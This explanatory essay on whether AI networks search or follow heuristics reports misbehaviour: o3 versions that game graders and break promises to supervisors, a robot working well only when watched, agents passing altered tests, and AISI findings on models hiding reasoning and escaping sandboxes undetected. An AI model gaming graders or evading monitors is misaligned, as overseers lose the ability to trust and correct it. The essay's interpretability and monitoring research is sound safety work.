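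Heuristics can still produce behaviour that looks like deception. Suppose a cleaning robot loses reward for skipping corners only when a supervisor's camera is on, and a small light shows when the camera is on. The robot may learn to clean the corners only when it sees the light. It would then pass every inspection and do worse work in between, without predicting anything about its supervisor or having any objective beyond its usual reward. This robot would be easier to catch than a planner. If someone covered the light and left the camera running, the robot would skip the corners, while a planner that understood cameras might still clean them.

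*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* suggests that systems that search are more likely to fail catastrophically in new situations than equally capable controllers. Hubinger's co-author reached a similar conclusion from the idea that controllers tend to stop working. Both claims are intuitions, and the agent that ran to the right didn't stop working when it missed the coin. It still ran competently.

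### Models that side with their grader

Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, tested what trained language models pursue. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents the process that scores its outputs (its grader) and adapts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. When the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeker behaves just like a model that follows its developers' intentions, so the researchers needed a way to tell the two apart.

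They did this by changing what the models believed. They wrote articles, papers and textbooks that treated invented facts as true, then trained two copies of a model on opposite versions. One copy might learn that the grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in the programming language Python, and that users prefer for-loops, which are longer. The other copy would learn the reverse. Both then did the same programming tasks, and the researchers calculated

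grader gap = rate_f(G_f, D_¬f) − rate_f(G_¬f, D_f)

Here f is a feature such as list comprehensions, ¬f is its opposite, G is what the grader prefers, and D is what the other party prefers. If the first copy used comprehensions 80 per cent of the time and the second 30 per cent, the gap would be 50 percentage points in the grader's favour.

The researchers applied this to several versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the average grader gap tended to grow during training. The gap changed comparatively little when the invented facts set two other parties, such as users and developers, against each other.

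They also tested honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a restricted tool, although it needed the tool to finish its task. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing tasks and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
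|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The later version's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded. The 87 per cent was close to its rate before it saw any of the documents, so by default it behaved much as if the grader rewarded finishing.

To check the method, the researchers compared an ordinary version of the open model gpt-oss-120b with one that Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, had trained to cheat on tests. The average gap was 33 points for the ordinary model and 86 for the one trained to cheat.

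These experiments show more than that o3 produced outputs that earned reward. Altering the model's belief about the grader changed its behaviour, so the later version must have used that information. This is good evidence about what Hubinger calls the behavioural objective, but it does not show whether the model searches. A model that compared several courses of action by how the grader would score each would give these results, but so would a mesa-controller that had learned to find out what the grader scores highly and do it.

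Højmark and colleagues also leave open why a model seeks approval. It may value approval for its own sake, or it may seek approval to avoid modification and so protect some other objective. Only the second resembles deceptive alignment. They point out that a model can even cheat without reasoning about reward, since it may just have learned to insert a line of code that skips difficult tests. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that motives similar to reward-seeking may be just as plausible and would carry different risks.

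The effect may also not be general. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. Differences in the amount or kind of training might explain this, but one failed replication can't establish the cause.

### How varied training could spread reward-seeking

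Traits can spread during training even if nobody rewards them. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tracks this with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. In its simplest form, the change in a trait's average level is

Δz̄ = Cov(r, z) / r̄

where z is the trait, r is the reward, r̄ is the average reward, and Cov measures how far the trait and the reward vary together. Suppose half of a model's answers are long, and that long answers earn 0.6 on average and short ones 0.4 because the long ones tend to include more checking. If training multiplies the frequency of each answer in proportion to its reward, the share of long answers rises from 50 to 60 per cent, even though the reward is for correctness alone. In the paper's toy experiment, a trait with no direct effect on reward likewise rose when it went along with good actions and fell when it went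 along with bad ones. A trait that no action displayed could not spread at all.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework for measuring the training pressures that make traits more common. Variety in training may be one such pressure. *Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

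Suppose training rewards a model 1,000 times. If all the rewards come from one environment, a trick that works only there can receive all 1,000. If they come from 1,000 different environments, each local trick receives at most one, while a strategy that works everywhere can still receive all of them. In the toy model from *Physics of RL*, enough variety can make reward-seeking dominate by the end of training even if it starts out very rare. The boundary between where it dominates and where it doesn't is nearly a straight line on a log-log plot, so the variety needed grows roughly as a power of how rare reward-seeking is at the start.

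This resembles Hubinger's argument that variety favours search, but it supports a different conclusion. Varied training favours whatever works in many environments, which need not be a search procedure. A habit of looking for signs of what the grader checks for, and then doing that, could work across thousands of tasks, much as Chapman's rule works for thousands of fly balls. The Price equation describes how common such a habit becomes, and gives the same result whether the model compares plans or follows a rule.

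## What each answer means for interpretability

To find out whether a trained network compares plans or follows a rule, researchers have to examine it or disturb it and watch how it responds. Both are easier with an interpretability target, meaning a structure to look for.

Suppose a neural network controls a simulated fielder. It receives a camera image 60 times a second and outputs a push in some direction, and after training it catches nearly every ball. The table lists what a researcher might look for inside the network.

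| If the network has | Target | In the catching network | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| An explicit model | State representation | Activity that tracks the ball and the fielder | Alter it and watch the running change |
| | Transition predictor | A part that turns the present state and a push into the next state | Give it altered states and compare its output with the simulator's |
| Search | Store of candidates | Several possible runs, all active at once | Suppress the favourite and see whether the fielder takes another |
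| | Evaluator | A score for each run | Raise the score of a poor run |
| Only a heuristic | Sensed quantity | The rate at which the tangent of the elevation angle rises | Disturb it and see whether the running cancels the disturbance |
| | Reference value | The rate at which this ball began to rise | Change it and see whether the fielder holds the new rate |
| | Link to action | Weights that turn an error into a push | Double them and see whether the same error produces twice the push |

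A network can have some of these parts without the others. The simulated fielder in *The predictive outfielder* predicts the landing place but has no alternative plans to score. The Sokoban agent has alternative routes but no total score for either. So finding a good state representation is no reason to assume that the network also has a predictor or an evaluator.

An evaluator would show a researcher the network's goal. A sensed quantity helps a researcher predict where the network will fail, much as McBeath's group used one to predict which pop-ups would make a fielder stagger.

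### A probe that finds the ball

Suppose a linear probe can read the ball's height and distance from the catching network's activations to within a few centimetres. The network would need this information to predict where the ball will land, but an angle controller could also have it, because the tangent of the elevation angle is the height divided by the distance.

A probe that decodes the landing place can mislead, because the fielder may never have computed it. In the earlier example, the ball has horizontal and vertical speeds of 20 m/s. After two seconds, a fielder who started ten metres too deep is running in at 2.45 m/s with 2.08 seconds left, so the ball will land 5.1 metres ahead. If all flights last equally long, a probe can work out the landing place from the fielder's position and speed, whatever rule produced that speed.

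A researcher can separate the two mechanisms by moving the represented ball along the fielder's line of sight. For a fielder standing at the landing place, the ball is 20.4 metres up and 41.5 metres away after two seconds. From then on, the researcher halves both numbers inside the network. The tangent of the elevation angle stays the same, so an angle controller should stay where it is. A predictor now represents a ball 10.2 metres up, moving at half its real speed. That ball would land about six metres in front of the fielder under normal gravity, so the predictor should run in.

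If the fielder stays still, the network may not use the activity that the probe reads. The researcher can check this by multiplying only the represented height by 1.5.

| Change inside the network | Landing predictor | Angle controller | Network that ignores this activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve height and distance | Runs in | Stays still | Stays still |
| Multiply height by 1.5 | Runs back | Runs back | Stays still |

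The result would be harder to interpret if a predictor estimated gravity as it watched. Halving every distance also halves the apparent gravity, and under half the gravity the smaller, slower ball would still land at the fielder's feet. People in the altered-gravity experiment seem to have picked up most of the change in gravity, so the researcher should look closely at the first moments after the edit, before a predictor could re-estimate gravity.

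Hiding the ball is a simpler but weak test, because a fielder who keeps running at the same speed will often arrive on time. The researcher could hide the ball after two seconds and also move the running fielder three metres back, while letting the network see the ground shift. A predictor should then speed up to about 3.9 m/s, while a network that only keeps its last speed will finish three metres short.

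### The test for the controlled variable

Perceptual control theory, which William Powers set out in 1973, offers a general method for finding what a heuristic controls. It treats behaviour as a way of keeping perceptions at chosen values. *Control blindness* gives the example of a person adjusting a shower. The perceptual signal is how warm the water feels, the reference signal is how warm the person wants it, and the difference between them determines how the person turns the tap.

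Watching how someone moves may not reveal what they are controlling. In *Doing Research on Purpose* (2014), Richard Marken suggests asking a friend to keep a fingertip aligned with yours while you move your finger. You can see the friend's movements as reactions to yours, or as a way of keeping the gap between the fingertips at zero.

The test for the controlled variable starts with a guess about which quantity a person is controlling. As *To Mix or Not To Mix?* describes it, the experimenter disturbs that quantity repeatedly. If the person cancels the disturbances, this supports the guess. If not, the experimenter tries another guess. *Living Control Systems* applies this reasoning to the knee jerk. The doctor's hammer stretches a thigh muscle, and the muscle contracts to undo the stretch, producing the kick.

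The mathematics of a simple control loop shows what to expect. Let p be the controlled quantity, r its reference value, d the disturbance and o the agent's output:

p = o + d and o = k(r − p), so p = (kr + d) / (1 + k)

A disturbance therefore shifts p by only d / (1 + k). Suppose a heater has k = 9, so it adds nine degrees of warmth for every degree the room falls below target. An open window that would otherwise cool the room by ten degrees will cool it by one.

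A probe needs variation to learn from, but a quantity that an agent controls well hardly varies. In good catches by a fielder who uses OAC, optical acceleration stays close to zero, so a researcher who trains probes only on good catches could easily miss the quantity that matters most.

Two candidates may also be so similar that a person who controls one will keep the other steady too. Marken uses computer simulations in such cases. In one tracking task, two people used a mouse to keep a cursor level with a target that moved up and down. They could have been controlling the vertical distance between cursor and target or the angle of the line joining them, since both are zero when the cursor and target are level. Widening the horizontal gap shrinks the angle produced by a given vertical error but leaves the vertical distance unchanged. The people tracked less accurately as the gap widened.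 A simulation that controlled the angle reproduced 99 per cent of the variation in their performance across gaps, compared with 51 per cent for one that controlled distance. The distance model could also fit, but only with a separate allowance for poor eyesight at each of four gaps.

### Testing a trained network

Researchers can run the same test on the catching network more thoroughly than on a person:

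1. They list candidates, such as the tangent's rate of rise, its acceleration, the bearing and the distance to the predicted landing place.
2. They disturb the ball's image and calculate how much each candidate would change if the fielder ran exactly as before.
3. They let the network respond and measure how much of that change remains.
4. They look for internal activity that follows the best candidate, alter it, and check that the fielder responds as it did to the disturbed image.

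For example, researchers could make the ball's image rise 20 per cent faster for the second half of the flight. A network that stores the initial rate should run back until that rate returns, whereas one that compares each moment only with the one before should react to the jump and then let the faster rise continue. *Comparison of Baseball Catching Models* demonstrates this weakness in OAC.

The test can show what a network keeps steady without showing how. A planner also resists disturbances, and the one Belousov and colleagues built kept the tangent rising evenly without representing any angle. The disturbances therefore have to affect the candidates differently, as halving the ball's height and distance does. Researchers also have to think of the right candidate, which may be an unnamed combination of quantities.

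The test also requires an agent that can respond to the disturbance. A fielder already running at top speed can't cancel a further disturbance, and a network that labels photographs has no chance to correct its answer. A very strange disturbance may also confuse a network that would have cancelled a milder one.

The method could extend to AI agents that write software. Such an agent might aim for a program that works or for one that passes its tests. A researcher could change a test so that a correct program fails it. If the agent breaks the program to pass the test, that suggests it is controlling the test result, though it may have interpreted the altered test as a new requirement. Højmark and colleagues used similar reasoning when they set a grader's preferences against those of users.

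### Search that is hard to recognise

Finding a search process may be harder than finding a controlled quantity. *Searching for Search* (NicholasKees and janus, 2022) argues that a network's search may look nothing like a program that lists complete solutions and scores them.

Like Hubinger and colleagues, they measure search in bits, so choosing one of 1,024 routes takes ten bits. If seven-eighths of the routes cross a closed bridge, someone who notices the closure gains three bits without examining any route. People often narrow their options this way. A chess player looks for threats that any good plan must deal with, and a traveller planning a long trip knows it will involve an airport before choosing where to go.

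A network that searches like this may never store a complete candidate. The catching network might first determine whether it has to turn round to reach the ball, then how fast to run. A researcher who looked for several complete candidate runs would find none and might wrongly conclude that the network doesn't search.

The design of transformers also limits the kind of search we should expect to find in them. In a single pass, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, and the layers don't share weights. If a search needs to score candidates five times in sequence, training has to produce the scorer separately in five places. NicholasKees and janus think it more likely that early layers find a rough answer and later layers revise it. They also accept that a transformer may use only a large collection of heuristics.

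Interventions still leave some uncertainty. NicholasKees and janus ask how to make a chess network treat a king as safe without altering much else that it represents about the board. They suggest methods that measure many things at once, because researchers don't yet know which hypotheses are worth testing.

A search process that can serve many goals can't have a single goal built into it, so it must receive the goal as an input. One promising way to find such a process is to give a network many goals and look for a part whose activity changes with the goal while the process that receives its output stays the same.

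### Redirecting the search

John Wentworth proposed using such a part to control what an AI system pursues. Researchers would find the network's search process and the place where it receives its goal, then write in the goal they want, expressed in the network's own concepts. In the agent that aims for red things instead of doors, they would replace "red" with "door" and leave the route-finding alone. Wentworth expects this to deal with objectives that training instilled by mistake, although developers would still have to decide what the goal should be.

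The main objection is that choosing between candidates may be a small part of finding a plan. A network limited to 10^15 operations might examine ten of 10^100 possible plans, or perhaps a million. Picking one plan out of 10^100 takes about 332 bits, and comparing a million plans supplies only about 20. The other 312 have to come from whatever generates the million plans, and training may have shaped that generator around the old goal. If the maze agent's generator proposes only routes to red things, the best a new evaluator can do is choose the route to the red thing nearest a door.

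Wentworth replies that good ways of generating plans often depend on the environment rather than the goal. In a maze, the straight-line distance to the target, found by ignoring the walls, is a useful guide for any start and finish. A general search process would also call itself to solve smaller problems, such as reaching the next junction. Researchers would replace only the outermost goal and let the process set its own smaller ones.

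The two sides differ most clearly over people. Wentworth points out that an employee can work out how to do many unrelated tasks, from finding emergency housing to shipping books abroad, but also grants that most people rely mostly on stored habits. The critic who raised the objection accepts that a network could have the structure Wentworth describes, but expects real systems to be more closely tuned to their training, with search playing a minor role. The critic's view seems the better guess for the networks studied so far, since even the Sokoban agent has no separate evaluator to rewrite.

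### If there is no search to redirect

Some controllers are easy to redirect without any search. Turning a thermostat from 20 degrees to 18 changes its goal by changing its reference value.

This wouldn't work in the catching network, because any constant positive rate leads the fielder to the ball, and changing the reference rate changes only the path. To send the fielder somewhere else, a researcher would have to falsify what the network senses, for example by simulating a ball that lands five metres to the left. A researcher can therefore understand a heuristic completely and still find no single place where its goal is stored.

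Partial knowledge of a network would still help people oversee it. If researchers found that activity representing a camera's light determines whether the cleaning robot does the corners, they could predict when it would skip them and retrain it with the light covered. They would not need to understand the rest of the network, whereas Wentworth's proposal requires them to locate both the search process and its goal.

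### Auditing an agent through its choices

An auditor who can't inspect a network's internals could use the method from the theorem about general agents, which recovers transition probabilities from the bets an agent accepts. The method works on a company's private system as long as the auditor can give the system goals and see its first action.

The number of questions depends on how much the auditor wants to know. In the environment with 20 states and five actions, asking about every threshold with 25 trials per bet takes about 50,000 questions. If the agent switches sides only once as the threshold rises, the auditor can halve the range with each question, which cuts the total to about 10,000. An environment with 1,000 states and ten actions would still take about 50 million questions with this method.

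A safety auditor rarely needs an agent's whole world model, though. Five questions may be enough to work out how likely the agent's choices imply it is that a clean-up command also deletes the backups. If that probability is 5 per cent and the company's logs show that it happens 30 per cent of the time, the agent either misjudges the command or chooses badly, and both are reasons to keep it away from the backups.

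A more accurate estimate takes few extra questions, but the agent must perform optimally on much longer goals. To guarantee that an estimate of a 1 per cent risk is off by no more than a tenth of a percentage point, the auditor needs bets on about 9,900 trials. Halving the range with each question keeps the number of questions to 14, but the guarantee holds only if the agent matches the best possible policy on goals almost 20,000 steps deep.

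Even with the simpler bets in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, the number of goals the agent must be competent at grows exponentially with depth, so no auditor could check them all. If the agent also chooses at random, picking one side 60 per cent of the time, the auditor must repeat the question about 65 times to have a 95 per cent chance of identifying the preferred side, unless the agent reports its probabilities directly.

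Researchers also can't infer the agent's goals from its answers, and the method assumes that the agent is trying to win the bets. Questions about thousands of imaginary trials look a lot like a test, and an agent that recognises a test may answer differently.

### Why written reasoning is not enough

For language models, the easiest thing to inspect is the reasoning they write out before they answer. If a model compares several plans there, anyone can read them. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the usual arrangement, in which one AI agent reviews another's actions and written reasoning to stop it before it does harm.

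*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a technical report from AISI (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), finds that many of the properties this depends on are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. The Chinese technology news service 凤凰网科技 (2026) gives the main figures in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*. Without writing down any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Previously tested models could only solve problems of up to about six minutes this way.

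A plan for misbehaving may need less reasoning than a 40-minute mathematics problem, so a model could form such a plan without leaving any trace of it in its text. The result doesn't show how Astra solves the problems. Astra could search internally, apply many learned heuristics or recognise a familiar pattern, and researchers would need to study its activations to tell which.

Models can also control what they write in their reasoning. When AISI asked them to leave certain content out, recent models did this better than older ones, though they struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. These tests used explicit instructions, so they don't show how often models omit things unprompted. But in 96 per cent of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, and OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told a monitor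 was watching.

Chains of thought may become harder to monitor as models improve. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models whose initial training made them better at predicting text are also better at reasoning without writing out their reasoning. Reinforcement learning can make models better at controlling what they write.

Monitoring only actions has limits too. AISI told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, which restrict what a program can reach, under a monitor that checked only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45 per cent of the attempts that Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15 per cent for earlier models. Even without its safeguards, Mythos 5.2 refused in 64 per cent of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 per cent of all runs. The monitor caught nearly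 every escape that required the most complicated actions.

AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability broadly enough to include evidence beyond a model's actions and outputs. For plans short enough to form without being written out, that evidence would have to come from the model's activations or from tests that disrupt its apparent goal.
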